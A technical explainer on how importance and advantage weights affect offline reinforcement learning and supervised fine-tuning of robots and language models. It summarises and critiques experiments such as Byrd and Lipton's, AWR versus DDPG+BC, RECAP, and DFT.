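In the help-article log, all the records share one state, so the actions compete for probability, and each ends training with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. If every record instead has a different image or sensor reading, a large network may be able to fit all the records at once, and then even very unequal weights can make little difference.

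### How the effect of weights fades

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 pictures of each. They gave one animal up to 256 times the weight of the other and trained for 1,000 passes through the data. Early in training, the networks labelled more test pictures as the heavily weighted animal. By the end, the share of pictures labelled as dogs had no clear relation to the weights.

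On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models also agreed on a picture's label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. The first figure is slightly inflated because each of those models' labels was a majority vote of nine runs. Still, changing the weights apparently affected the labels little more than changing the random starting point did.

Two examples are enough to show why. Let a cat have x = −1 and a dog x = 1, and let the classifier compute a score ax + b, where a positive score means "dog". The *margin* m of an example is its score, with the sign reversed for cats, so a positive margin means a correct label. Common classification losses are close to exp(−m) when m is large. If the dog has a weight of 256, the total loss is about

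256 · exp(−(a + b)) + exp(−(a − b))

For any fixed a, the best b is ½ ln 256 ≈ 2.8, which puts the boundary between the two labels at x = −2.8/a. With a = 3, the boundary is at −0.92, very close to the cat. With a = 30, it is at −0.09, close to the midpoint. Since both examples are on the correct side, raising a always lowers the loss, so training keeps raising a and the boundary approaches the midpoint whatever the weights are. Multiplying exp(−m) by 256 is the same as subtracting 5.5 from the margin m, which is a large change when margins are around 5 but negligible when they are in the hundreds.

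Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved versions of this argument in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. If a linear classifier can separate the training data, gradient descent approaches the boundary with the largest margin under any bounded positive weights, and the weights affect only how fast it does so. The bound on the remaining error shrinks as 1/log t after t steps, so halving the bound reached after a thousand steps takes a million steps. They prove a similar result for neural networks with a vanishingly small penalty on the size of the parameters, under assumptions that exclude constants like b inside the network.

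When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases, the most extreme weights took over 100 passes through the data to lose their effect. People usually stop after three or four, so in practice weights can change a network a great deal even if their effect would disappear with longer training.

The explanation also fits what happened when Byrd and Lipton changed the training method. An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, keeps *a* from growing, and it restored some of the weighting's effect. Dropout, which does not limit the parameters, restored none of it. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, preserved some of the effect, but it is unclear why. Byrd and Lipton point out that this is awkward for anyone who wants a particular weighting, because the result depends on the strength of an apparently unrelated penalty.

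Removing examples has a different effect from giving them small weights. When Byrd and Lipton removed many pictures of one of two animals, the trained networks favoured the other, and weighting the remaining pictures to compensate did not correct this. The boundary with the largest margin depends on which examples are in the data but not on how many times each one is counted. The effect of drawing some examples more often should therefore fade, as the effect of weighting them does.

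Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the cat and dog experiment with weights of up to 128 to 1 and three random seeds. The differently weighted networks converged after about 230 passes. As before, an L2 penalty restored some of the effect of weighting and dropout did not. Weighting did help a small network on an imbalanced two-dimensional toy problem. Vo also tested a change in the mix of inputs and found almost no benefit from weighting, but that test is uninformative because all the classifiers, including one trained on the correct mix, were right only about 50.3% of the time on a two-way choice.

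### Several actions in one state

These findings concern networks that can label every training example correctly. In the help-article log, no policy can do that, because giving B a probability of 1 would make the loss on A and C infinite. Longer training only brings the policy closer to the shares that the weights set. Xu and colleagues prove the corresponding result for linear classifiers, showing that the weights permanently determine the solution on the part of the data that no boundary can separate.

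Suppose each record includes the customer's browsing history and no two histories are alike. A large network could memorise which article each of the 100 customers saw and give that article a probability close to 1. Every loss would then be close to zero under any positive weights. A new customer would get whatever article similar customers had seen, which would usually be A.

The weights may have little effect even if the logged actions are partly random. Byrd and Lipton gave 5% of their training pictures of cats and dogs the wrong label, so no rule for telling cats from dogs could fit every label. The networks fitted the wrong labels too, and the weights still had little effect.

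Continuous actions have the same problem. Once a network's predicted steering angle matches the logged one in every record, the weighted squared distance is zero, whether a record's weight is 0.42 or 330. Kozakowski and colleagues proved that advantage-weighted regression turns into plain cloning in this way when no state occurs twice. A weight of exactly zero, however, removes the record. Hard filters and the q-exponential with its cutoff should therefore keep their effect even in a network that can fit everything, although the experiments on fading weights did not include policies.

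Most real logs lie in between. Their states never repeat exactly, but many are similar, so the outcome depends on whether the network is large enough to memorise the differences between them.

### Larger networks on mixed data

Cetin, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found in a study of over 50,000 experiments that larger networks made weighted imitation better. This suggests that fading isn't the main danger, because if it were, larger networks should do worse. They recorded four simulated robots learning tasks such as standing, walking and running, then recalculated all the rewards for one target task. Data from agents learning that task were enough to train a good policy, but adding the data from the other tasks made the policies worse.

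The table gives average scores for the four robots, where 100 is the return of the best trajectory in the data. The small networks have two layers of 256 units, and the large policy networks have five layers of 1,024. TD3 is TD3+BC without the penalty for departing from the logged actions.

| Method | Target task only, small network | Mixed tasks, small network | Mixed tasks, large network |
|---|---|---|---|
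| Implicit Q-learning | 90 | 71 | 93 |
| AWAC | 89 | 69 | 89 |
| TD3+BC | 82 | 69 | 93 |
| TD3 | 46 | 60 | 51 |

The most striking case was a simulated humanoid learning to stand. AWAC scored 62 with data from the standing task alone, 2 with walking and running data added, and 80 with the same mixed data and a larger network. The study did not test large networks on single-task data, so mixing may still do some harm at that size.

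The team also tested other explanations. Averaging five Q-networks instead of two helped only slightly. To test whether noise from unequal weights was the problem, they built a version of AWAC that draws each example with probability proportional to exp(A/β) and then weights the drawn examples equally. With large networks on the mixed data, this version averaged 83 and AWAC averaged 89. With five Q-networks, the averages rose to 89 and 92. Resampling clearly beat weighting in An and colleagues' toy problems, mainly because it tolerated larger steps. In the AWAC comparison, the team tuned the learning rate separately for each method, which may have removed that advantage.

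Cetin and colleagues suggest that a small network uses up its capacity on states that are irrelevant to the target task. This also explains why a larger network and weighting can both help. A small network can fit some states better only by fitting others worse, and the weights determine which states it fits better. A larger network faces less of this trade-off, but advantage weights still matter for choosing between different actions in similar states.

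The effects of the weights had not faded in these experiments. On the two-legged walker, AWAC scored 99 at standing after about 250 passes through the data, although only a sixth of the data came from agents learning to stand. A clone of that mixture would have spent much of its time walking, running and spinning. The network was large for the field but small for its data, with about 4 million parameters to fit 18 million action values, many of which included random noise added for exploration. Byrd and Lipton's image networks had only 10,000 labels to fit.

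Network size and design also change the earlier comparison between AWAC and implicit Q-learning on the D4RL mazes. With small networks, Cetin and colleagues measured averages of 35 for AWAC and 59 for implicit Q-learning. With plain large networks, the averages were 46 and 69. With large networks of a newer design and five Q-networks, both methods averaged 65. Part of the original gap therefore came from the networks and their settings rather than from how the two methods estimate advantages.

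### Can size replace trajectory weights?

Cetin and colleagues then trained large networks with uniform sampling on six of the imbalanced datasets, in which 90% of the trajectories are random. They compared the total scores with those Hong and colleagues had published for reweighted trajectories. Implicit Q-learning scored 500.5 with a large network and 478.1 with reweighting. Cetin and colleagues conclude that reweighting is not needed.

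The result for implicit Q-learning supports this only in part. The score of 500.5 comes from the better of two large designs, and the other scored 467.4. On the three datasets where the good trajectories came from a medium-quality policy, the better design scored 218 in total, compared with 166 for reweighting. On the three with expert trajectories, it scored 283, compared with 312 for reweighting.

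The conclusion does not hold for TD3+BC, which scored 326.5 with a large network and 474.6 with reweighting. This is probably because the random majority of the data still influences its unweighted penalty, even when the network is larger. Implicit Q-learning already gives poor actions less weight when it trains the policy, so the comparison is more between weighting trajectories and weighting actions than between weighting and not weighting. Action weights were not always enough, since AWAC also uses them and reached only 431.5.

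The comparison was also uncontrolled. The reweighted scores came from earlier runs by a different team, while the new runs used ten Q-networks and settings tuned separately for each dataset. The scores reported for the new runs come from the better of two ways of choosing actions at test time. Cetin and colleagues did not combine large networks with reweighted trajectories, which might work better together than either does alone.

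### How much of the value function reaches the policy

Weighted imitation is only one way to turn a value function into a policy. Park and colleagues compared three methods of policy extraction, using the same learned value functions for each:

- AWR, which imitates logged actions with exponential advantage weights.
- DDPG+BC, which trains the policy to maximise Q(s,m(s)) + α log π(a|s), where m(s) is the policy's average action, a is the logged action and α sets the strength of the cloning term.
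- SfBC, which draws several actions from a clone and takes the one with the highest Q.

In tests on eight tasks, each with two ways of learning values, DDPG+BC matched or beat AWR in 15 of the 16 settings, counting scores within 5% of the best as ties. The table shows the results with implicit Q-learning. Scores are comparable only within a row because the scales differ between tasks.

| Task | AWR | SfBC | DDPG+BC |
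|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot, exploratory data | 99 | 140 | 191 |
| Running robot, exploratory data | 71 | 77 | 101 |
| Large maze, many goals | 51 | 58 | 58 |
| Large maze, one goal | 12 | 24 | 17 |
| Kitchen tasks | 80 | 75 | 86 |
| Hopping robot, D4RL | 53 | 43 | 52 |
| Walking robot, D4RL | 73 | 68 | 81 |
| Robot arm controlled from images | 23 | 14 | 20 |

The differences were largest on exploratory data, which contain many kinds of behaviour but few good examples of the task. A policy that can only copy the behaviour it was trained on is at a disadvantage with such data.

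For example, suppose drivers in some situation braked with a strength of 1 or 2, equally often, and the learned value is Q(a) = −(a − 3)², so the estimated best strength is 3. AWR with β = 1 gives the stronger braking e³ ≈ 20 times the weight of the weaker, and a policy that predicts the weighted average brakes at 1.95. Lowering β cannot raise this above 2. A policy that maximises Q minus a penalty equal to the average squared distance to the logged actions brakes at 2.25, or at 2.86 if the penalty is a tenth as strong.

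AWR uses Q only to grade the logged actions, which gives one number per record. DDPG+BC also uses the slope of Q, which shows how to change each part of an action to improve it. For a robot with 21 motors, the slope gives 21 numbers for every state. SfBC uses no weights but stays close to the logged behaviour, and it scored about halfway between the other two on the walking robot's exploratory data. This suggests that weighting and staying within the logged actions both lower AWR's score.

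Park and colleagues give two further reasons. The first is that sharp weights leave few effective examples, and AWR with a low temperature overfitted badly on a dataset of only 100,000 steps. The second is that AWR can reduce to plain behavioral cloning when every state is unique, because all its weights are positive.

The researchers separately varied the amount of data for the value function and for the policy to find out what limited each method. In the maze with many goals, AWR's results depended mainly on the amount of policy data at every temperature they tried, and better values hardly helped. With DDPG+BC, either value data or policy data could be the limit, depending on α. They also improved policies from implicit Q-learning on many tasks, without any retraining, by moving each action slightly up the gradient of Q at test time, so policy training had evidently left some of the information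 in Q unused.

### When following Q goes wrong

Park and colleagues advise practitioners never to use weighted imitation and always to use a method like DDPG+BC. But a policy that follows Q more closely also relies more on Q's errors. If braking harder than 2 causes rear-end collisions that are missing from the log, the AWR policy in the example is safer.

Cetin and colleagues drew 50 actions from a trained policy and took the one with the highest Q. For implicit Q-learning, this raised the average score on the D4RL mazes from 65 to 77, but lowered it from 88 to 72 on the ordinary locomotion datasets and from 83 to 51 on the imbalanced ones. They attribute the difference to the wider range of behaviour in the maze data, which supports better estimates of Q.

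TD3+BC extracts its policy in nearly the same way as DDPG+BC, yet it did badly on the imbalanced data. This doesn't conflict with Park and colleagues' result, because they used value functions trained only on logged actions and kept them fixed during extraction. TD3+BC learns its values using the current policy's actions, some of which are not in the log, so errors in Q and in the policy can reinforce each other.

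Töpperwien and colleagues found another limit in 2026 when they repeated part of their goal-conditioned study with DDPG+BC. GCIVL can't use DDPG+BC because it has no Q(s,a) whose slope the policy could follow. With AWR, GCIVL succeeded in up to 91% of attempts at moving a cube, the best result of the four algorithms on that task.

Quasimetric RL could use DDPG+BC only with an extra model that predicts the effects of actions. On the medium maze, 59% of its settings came within a tenth of its best success rate with AWR, but only 2% did with DDPG+BC and the extra model. Because the extra model changes the algorithm, this drop cannot be attributed to DDPG+BC alone. The other two algorithms needed no extra model and were about as sensitive to their settings with DDPG+BC as with AWR. The advice therefore depends on the value function, and weighted imitation remains the simplest choice for some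 value functions.

### Conditioning on the advantage

A different approach is to give the policy the advantage as an input instead of using it as a weight, as Qing and colleagues do in *A2PO*. In a simple version, each logged action has a label, "good" if its advantage is above some threshold and "poor" otherwise. The network learns to predict the action from the state and the label. When it acts, the label is always "good". By Bayes' rule, the resulting policy is

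π(a|s, good) = μ(a|s) · P(good|s,a) / P(good|s)

This is the behaviour policy multiplied by a factor that favours better actions, like the target of advantage weighting. In the help-article log, with the threshold at zero, it gives B 96% of the probability and C 4%, the same as the hard filter. If the input were the advantage itself and the program set it to the highest value, the policy would always choose C.

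Unlike filtering, conditioning still trains the network on the poor actions. When a robot drops a shirt, the recording still contains information about what shirts look like and how the robot's arms move, and a network can learn from this without imitating the mistake. But conditioning does not prevent memorisation. If every state is unique, a flexible network can predict each logged action from the state alone, without using the label.

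The robotics company Physical Intelligence used this approach in *π*0.6* (2025), a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Its training method, RECAP ("RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies"), starts with offline training on a broad collection of data. The robot then attempts a task while people step in to correct it. A value function estimates the advantage of each action in the demonstrations, attempts and corrections, and the policy trains on all of this data with the advantage as an input.

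The trained robots could fold laundry in real homes, assemble boxes and make espresso drinks. On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. These gains came from the whole procedure, including the new attempts and corrections, so they do not show that conditioning works better than weighting. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes RECAP as alternating between collecting a batch of data and updating the policy offline, which lets people test each new policy before the next round and lets the robot fill gaps in coverage.

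RLinf's *RECAP*, a version of the method in a software library, trains on existing data without any new attempts. It also uses *classifier-free guidance*, a technique from image generation that exaggerates the effect of a label. In terms of probabilities, the guided policy is proportional to

μ(a|s) · [π(a|s, good) / μ(a|s)]^g

where g = 1 is ordinary conditioning and larger values strengthen the label's influence. Suppose the help-article log labels each success "good" and each failure "poor". With g = 1, the policy chooses A 60% of the time and has a true success rate of 0.46. With g = 5, it chooses B 71% of the time and the success rate rises to 0.54. With g = 10, it chooses C 71% of the time and the rate falls to 0.34. Raising g therefore carries the same risk as lowering the temperature of an advantage weight.

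## Weighted fine-tuning of language models on fixed responses

Language models also learn from fixed logs, which are sets of prompts with stored responses written by people, another model or an earlier copy of the same model. *Supervised fine-tuning* continues a model's training on these responses, and it is behaviour cloning when all examples have equal weight.

### Tokens as actions

*Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes text generation in reinforcement learning terms. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model's probability for each possible token. A response is a trajectory, and its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Usually the only reward comes at the end, for example 1 if the answer to a mathematics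 problem is correct and 0 if it isn't.

Each sequence of tokens leads to its own state, as in Jiang and Xie's tree-shaped problem, so state-action density ratios do not avoid the long product of one-step ratios. If a model makes each of 200 tokens 1% more likely than the behaviour policy did, the importance ratio of the response is 1.01²⁰⁰ ≈ 7.3, compared with 0.13 if it makes each token 1% less likely. Many reasoning responses run to thousands of tokens, so the same change per token would give much more extreme ratios.

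### A lower bound on expected reward

A common recipe is to discard the failed responses and fine-tune on the rest. Let μ(y) be the behaviour policy's probability of a response y, π(y) the model's probability, and R(y) a reward that is never negative. The expected reward is then

J(π) = Σ μ(y) · u(y) · R(y), where u(y) = π(y)/μ(y)

For every positive number u, u ≥ 1 + log u. Substituting this gives

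J(π) ≥ Σ μ(y)R(y) log π(y) + a constant that does not depend on π

If the reward R is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the reward-weighted sum of log-probabilities includes only successful responses, so fine-tuning on them maximises a lower bound on the expected reward. *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof. The reward-weighted regression that Peters and Schaal used for robots is based on the same bound.

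The two sides of the inequality are equal only at u = 1. At u = 7.3 the right-hand side is only 3.0, and at u = 0.01 it is −3.6. If the model itself generated the responses, the bound is exact at the start of training, so any policy that raises the bound from its starting value also has a higher expected reward. The bound loosens as the model moves away from its starting point. If someone else wrote the responses, the bound is loose from the beginning.

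In the help-article log, always showing B has an estimated success rate of 0.67, but the bound for that policy is minus infinity because it gives zero probability to the successes of A and C. The policy that maximises the bound chooses each article in proportion to its successes, as sharp weights based on single returns did, and has a true success rate of 0.46. Filtering therefore improves on the behaviour policy but stays close to it. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) makes the same point about language models. Training without failed responses favours staying near the behaviour policy, which limits the model's progress until it generates new responses.

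### Reward-weighted fine-tuning

When rewards take more than two values, training can multiply each response's loss by its reward instead of filtering responses. Mukherjee and colleagues do this to teach models to ask clarifying questions. They simulate whole conversations, score each one, and weight all the model's responses in it by that score. The bound does not contain the ratio π/μ, so training does not require the behaviour policy's probabilities.

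However, the weights depend on where the reward scale starts. If two equally common responses have rewards of 9 and 10, training gives them probabilities of 47% and 53%. Subtracting 9 from both rewards gives the better response all the probability. In a second version, Mukherjee and colleagues subtract a mean reward for the prompt and divide by a standard deviation, both estimated from several conversations. Below-average conversations then have negative weights, so training lowers their probability. The lower bound no longer holds, and the possible error depends on the largest ratio between the new policy's probabilities and the old policy's.

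### Importance-weighted fine-tuning

In *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, Qin and Springenberg (2025) tighten the bound by introducing a third distribution q. They write π/μ as (q/μ) · (π/q) and apply the inequality only to the second factor. Each successful response then gets the weight q(y)/μ(y), and the bound becomes exact as q approaches π. In practice, q is a slightly older copy of the model, so the weights change as the model learns.

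Their example has two slot-machine arms. The left arm pays 1 with probability 1/2, the right arm always pays 1, and the log contains equally many pulls of each. Fine-tuning on the successes gives a policy that pulls the right arm two-thirds of the time and earns 5/6 on average. Setting q to that policy makes each success on the right arm count twice as much as one on the left, so the next policy pulls the right arm four times in five. Another round raises this to eight times in nine, and further rounds bring the policy closer to the best one.

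Qin and Springenberg describe this as recovering information from the discarded failures. That information comes from μ. Since the log contained both arms equally often, the right arm's larger number of successes must reflect a higher success rate.

The method also trusts lucky records. In the help-article log, each round multiplies an article's relative probability by its observed success rate s(a), so after k rounds

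π(a) ∝ μ(a) · s(a)^k = μ(a) · exp(k log s(a))

This has the form of an advantage weight, with the number of rounds in place of 1/β. The true success rate peaks at 0.55 after four rounds. After eight rounds, the policy shows C more often than B, and eventually it shows only C. Clipping the weights, which Qin and Springenberg do to control the variance of the weights, also limits this drift toward C.

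Their main experiment fits the theory less well than the slot machines do. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 selected reasoning traces written by another model. They did not have that model's probabilities, so they used their own starting model's probabilities for μ. The weight therefore measures how much training has already raised a response's probability, which is a poor indicator of whether the response is better than others.

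| Training on the 1,000 traces | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| Equal weights | 56.7% | 94.4% | 60.6% |
| Ratios for single tokens | 63.3% | 95.2% | 60.6% |
| Ratios for whole responses | 66.7% | 94.8% | 64.1% |

AIME, an American mathematics contest, has 30 problems a year, so the gain from 56.7% to 66.7% is three problems. Most of the baseline scores come from an earlier paper rather than from new runs.

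Qin and Springenberg's test on simulated robots is closer to the theory, because they could estimate μ by cloning the whole log. On data from three robots still in training, fine-tuning on the best 10% of trajectories averaged 57.6. Sampling those trajectories by quality raised the average to 63.5, and adding importance weights raised it to 67.2, compared with 70.9 for implicit Q-learning.

Capped ratios for whole responses had already appeared in 2024, in the Direct Q-function Optimization of Ji and colleagues. That method also learns from failed responses. It treats the language model's log-probabilities as part of a Q-function, through Q = β log π + V, and trains a separate value function V. Since the starting model had generated all the responses, μ was known. Each response's losses have the weight

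min(π(y)/μ(y), e), where e ≈ 2.72

The method raised Gemma-1.1-7B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 39.7% to 64.5%. Without the ratio in the language model's training loss, accuracy was between 56% and 59%. Ratios for whole responses can therefore be useful if the behaviour policy is known and the ratios are capped.

### Is one over the probability a flaw?

A different argument for weighting starts from the gradient of ordinary fine-tuning. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite the gradient for a stored response y* as an average over responses that the model might generate itself:

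−∇log π(y*) = −Σ π(y) · [1/π(y)] · 1(y = y*) · ∇log π(y), summed over all responses y

The term 1(y = y*) is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side looks like a *policy gradient*, the reinforcement learning update that makes a model's sampled responses more likely when they earn a reward. Here the reward is for matching the stored response exactly, and the update has an extra factor of 1/π. When the formula is applied to single tokens, this factor is 100 for a token with a probability of 0.01. Wu and colleagues blame it for unstable training and poor generalisation. *GFT* (2026) repeats the argument and describes fine-tuning as reinforcement learning with a very sparse reward and high variance.

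The algebra is correct, but the factor of 100 cancels on average. A model that sampled its own tokens would produce this one about once in 100 tries, so the average weight would be 1. An estimate based on such samples would be very noisy, but fine-tuning reads the token from the log instead of sampling it, which avoids this source of noise.

A language model gives every possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. For a stored token with probability p, the gradient of −log p with respect to that token's score has size 1 − p, which is 0.99 at p = 0.01 and 0.5 at p = 0.5. The gradient is therefore only about twice as large for the rarer token, even though 1/p is fifty times as large (100 versus 2).

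The formula is another way to write maximum likelihood and does not show that maximum likelihood is wrong. Wu and colleagues' remedy, *dynamic fine-tuning* (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability and treats that weight as a constant when computing the gradient. This cancels the factor 1/p, so training maximises the probability itself instead of its logarithm, as they note in their appendix.

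This makes a large difference when the log contains several actions for the same state. Cloning reproduces the frequencies in the log, but maximising the average probability of the logged actions leads the policy to choose only the most common one. On the help-article log, DFT would always show A and succeed a third of the time, which is worse than plain cloning. DFT would do well if the most common action were right and the others were mistakes.

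DFT also learns unfamiliar tokens slowly, because the size of the gradient on a token's score is now p(1 − p), or about 0.01 for a token with probability 0.01. If only that score changes, raising the token's probability from 0.01 to 0.5 takes about 19 times as many small steps as in ordinary fine-tuning. Starting from 0.0001, it takes nearly 1,000 times as many.

### Results of dynamic fine-tuning

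The case for DFT therefore depends on experiments. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 100,000 worked solutions from NuminaMath-CoT, a public collection of math problems. The table gives average accuracy on five test sets, with 16 attempts at each problem.

| Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.2% | 3.2% | 4.7% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 6.3% | 11.0% |
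| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6% | 9.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9% | 18.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3% | 23.6% | 37.2% |

DFT also beat ordinary fine-tuning at each of four learning rates, so smaller updates alone do not explain the gain. The argument about 1/π does not explain it well either, because it concerns whole responses and the gain came only from weighting tokens separately. Weighting each response by its full probability left Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at 15.8%, no better than before training. A response of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of less than one in a billion, so its weighted loss practically disappears.

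A better explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning makes the model imitate another author's phrasing, while DFT gives little weight to phrasing the model would not have used. After DFT, the training tokens with the lowest probabilities were mostly punctuation and connecting words such as "the" and "let". If this explanation is right, DFT's advantage should shrink when the stored solutions are better. On a more carefully checked dataset, ordinary fine-tuning brought Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to 29.2% and DFT brought it to 38.2%, so the gap narrowed from 13.6 points to 9.0. That run also made three passes through its data, so better solutions may not be the only reason the gap narrowed.

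The result reversed on factual questions. Wu and colleagues tested a model on Natural Questions, a set of questions people had asked online, and found that ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. They conclude that DFT reinforces a model's existing predictions and suits tasks the model is already fairly good at.

Comparisons of DFT with importance-weighted fine-tuning are mixed. In Wu and colleagues' own tests, DFT scored higher on four of the five models, but on Qwen2.5-Math-7B it scored 37.2%, against 39.6% for importance weighting. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DFT led by 1.3 points in one table and by 0.4 in another.

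### Anchoring the model

*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) shows that DFT's weighting of responses by their current probability corresponds to a particular choice of q in the lower bound, and that the resulting bound is tighter than the ordinary one whenever those probabilities differ. But this choice creates a feedback loop in which more probable responses get more weight, which makes them more probable still and reduces the effective sample size.

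A smaller step size could limit the damage, as in the methods that follow the effective sample size. Zhu and colleagues instead add a KL penalty to the DFT loss:

λ · KL(π_base‖π), with λ = 0.05

The penalty grows when the new model gives a low probability to tokens that are likely under the original model, π_base. They tested this on multiple-choice medical questions with LLaMA-2-7B and on mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives accuracy averaged over the separate tests, after training on 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

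| Training | Medical, 10,000 | Medical, 100,000 | Maths, 10,000 | Maths, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4% | 31.4% | 12.6% | 12.6% |
| Ordinary | 33.4% | 35.7% | 16.7% | 19.2% |
| Ordinary with penalty | 31.0% | 31.9% | 16.8% | 19.2% |
| DFT | 29.2% | 38.1% | 27.4% | 26.8% |
| DFT with penalty | 42.0% | 40.0% | 28.8% | 30.5% |

The penalty made little difference to DFT in mathematics with 10,000 examples but added nearly 13 points in medicine. In the medical training curves, DFT moves far from the original model while the anchored version stays close, which supports Zhu and colleagues' account. It is less clear why the same penalty made ordinary fine-tuning worse at medicine, or why the anchored method did better with 10,000 medical examples than with 100,000.

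The medical results also suggest that DFT isn't always bad for learning facts. With 10,000 examples, DFT scored below the model before fine-tuning, but with 100,000 it beat ordinary fine-tuning. More examples may give DFT enough steps to raise the probability of tokens that start out unlikely, though the experiment doesn't test this.

### Weighting a token by what comes after it

Developers often follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on its own responses. The model that scores best after fine-tuning is not always the best starting point for this stage. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared many ways of weighting tokens on logic puzzles. One method trained only on tokens whose probability was above a threshold, a stricter version of DFT's weighting towards probable tokens. For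 Qwen3-1.7B-Base, it gave the best scores after fine-tuning and the worst after reinforcement learning.

Their own method, PEAR, weights a token by whether the model would plausibly continue as the stored response does. With ρ as the one-step importance ratio and T as the number of tokens, the weight on token t is

γ^(T−t) · ρₜ₊₁ · ρₜ₊₂ · … · ρ_T

Suppose a stored response ends with tokens A, B and C. After A, the behaviour policy gave B a probability of 0.9 and then C a probability of 0.8, but the model being trained gives them 0.1 and 0.2. With γ = 1, the weight on A is (0.1 × 0.2)/(0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.03. The model would rarely follow A with B and C, so learning to write A from this response is of little use. A token's own probability doesn't affect its weight, so C, the last token, has a weight of 1 even though the model gives it a probability of only 0.2. PEAR clips the ratios, and one version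 gives all the tokens in a block the same weight to reduce the variance.

Another version gives every token the ratio of the whole response, π(y)/μ(y). If the log contains only the successful responses, this has a clear justification, because the average weighted gradient is

Σ μ(y) · [π(y)/μ(y)] · R(y) · ∇log π(y) = Σ π(y)R(y)∇log π(y)

This is the policy gradient for the success rate, and importance-weighted fine-tuning has the same gradient when q = π. The version that uses only later tokens lacks this justification, because correcting how often the model reaches a state requires the ratios of the tokens *before* it. The weights on later tokens are better understood as measuring whether the model can use the stored continuation.

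For the puzzles, Zhang and colleagues used about 100,000 correct solutions from Qwen3-8B, whose token probabilities they could compute. After fine-tuning and then identical reinforcement learning, Qwen3-1.7B-Base solved 38.3% of the puzzles on the first try with PEAR and 13.1% with ordinary fine-tuning. On AIME 2025, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 35% of the problems within eight tries, compared with 5%. These are the largest gains they report.

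### More weight for questions the model fails

Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, give every token in a response the same weight, based on how well the model currently does on the question. The model attempts the question twice before each update, and the stored solution gets the weight

w = 1 − (share of attempts that succeeded)

The weight is 1 if both attempts fail, 0.5 if one succeeds and 0 if both succeed. It estimates the advantage of a correct solution, which is the solution's reward of 1 minus the model's expected reward, or success rate. The method is only partly offline, because the model trains only on the stored solutions but has to generate new attempts to set the weights.

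Wen and colleagues used 10,000 multiple-choice mathematics questions with solutions from a much larger model. These are results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with GRPO as the reinforcement-learning comparison:

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8% | 56.4% | 25.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.9% | 52.2% | 17.2% |
| Weighted by failure | 5.4% | 57.4% | 26.3% |
| GRPO | 6.3% | 59.4% | 28.8% |

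Weighted fine-tuning did better than ordinary fine-tuning, but on MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond the weighted model was only slightly better than the model before fine-tuning. Much of the benefit may have come from avoiding the harm that ordinary fine-tuning did. When the weight is zero on questions the model can already solve, those examples don't change how it solves them. Wen and colleagues report that random weights did less well, so smaller updates don't fully explain the benefit. With the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, weighted and ordinary fine-tuning both scored 24.2% on MATH-500, far below GRPO's 36.2%.

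### Noise, or the thing to learn?

These methods move weight in different directions:

| Method | Gets more weight | Gets less weight |
|---|---|---|
| Importance-weighted fine-tuning | Responses that training has made likelier | Responses that training has made less likely |
| DFT, with or without an anchor | Tokens the model already expects | Tokens that surprise it |
| PEAR, by later tokens | Tokens with a continuation the model might write | Tokens that lead into unlikely text |
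| Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning | Questions the model fails | Questions it already solves |

DFT and Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning can give the same token very different weights. Suppose the model always fails a problem, and the stored solution contains a decisive step whose first token has a probability of 0.01. Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning gives that token full weight, while DFT gives it 1% of the weight. DFT's low weight is sensible for a connecting word with the same probability in the same solution, because full weight would train the model to copy an arbitrary choice of phrase.

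A token's probability alone cannot distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. If ten openings to a sentence are equally good, even a perfectly trained model gives each a probability of 0.1, and that uncertainty is aleatoric. If a model gives the name of a drug a probability of 0.1 because it has never learned which drug treats the disease, the uncertainty is epistemic, and this is the kind of token it should learn. DFT gives both tokens the same weight.

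This distinction explains much of the disagreement between the results. The Qwen mathematics models had already learned a good deal of mathematics, so many of the low-probability tokens in other authors' solutions probably reflected differences in style. On Natural Questions, the low-probability token was often the answer. PEAR separates some cases by using the probabilities of later tokens, but it can also reduce the weight on the first step of a method that the model hasn't learned yet, because the rest of that method will have low probability too. Failure rates show which questions need work, but not which tokens in the solution matter. None of these methods estimates epistemic uncertainty directly, for example with an ensemble.
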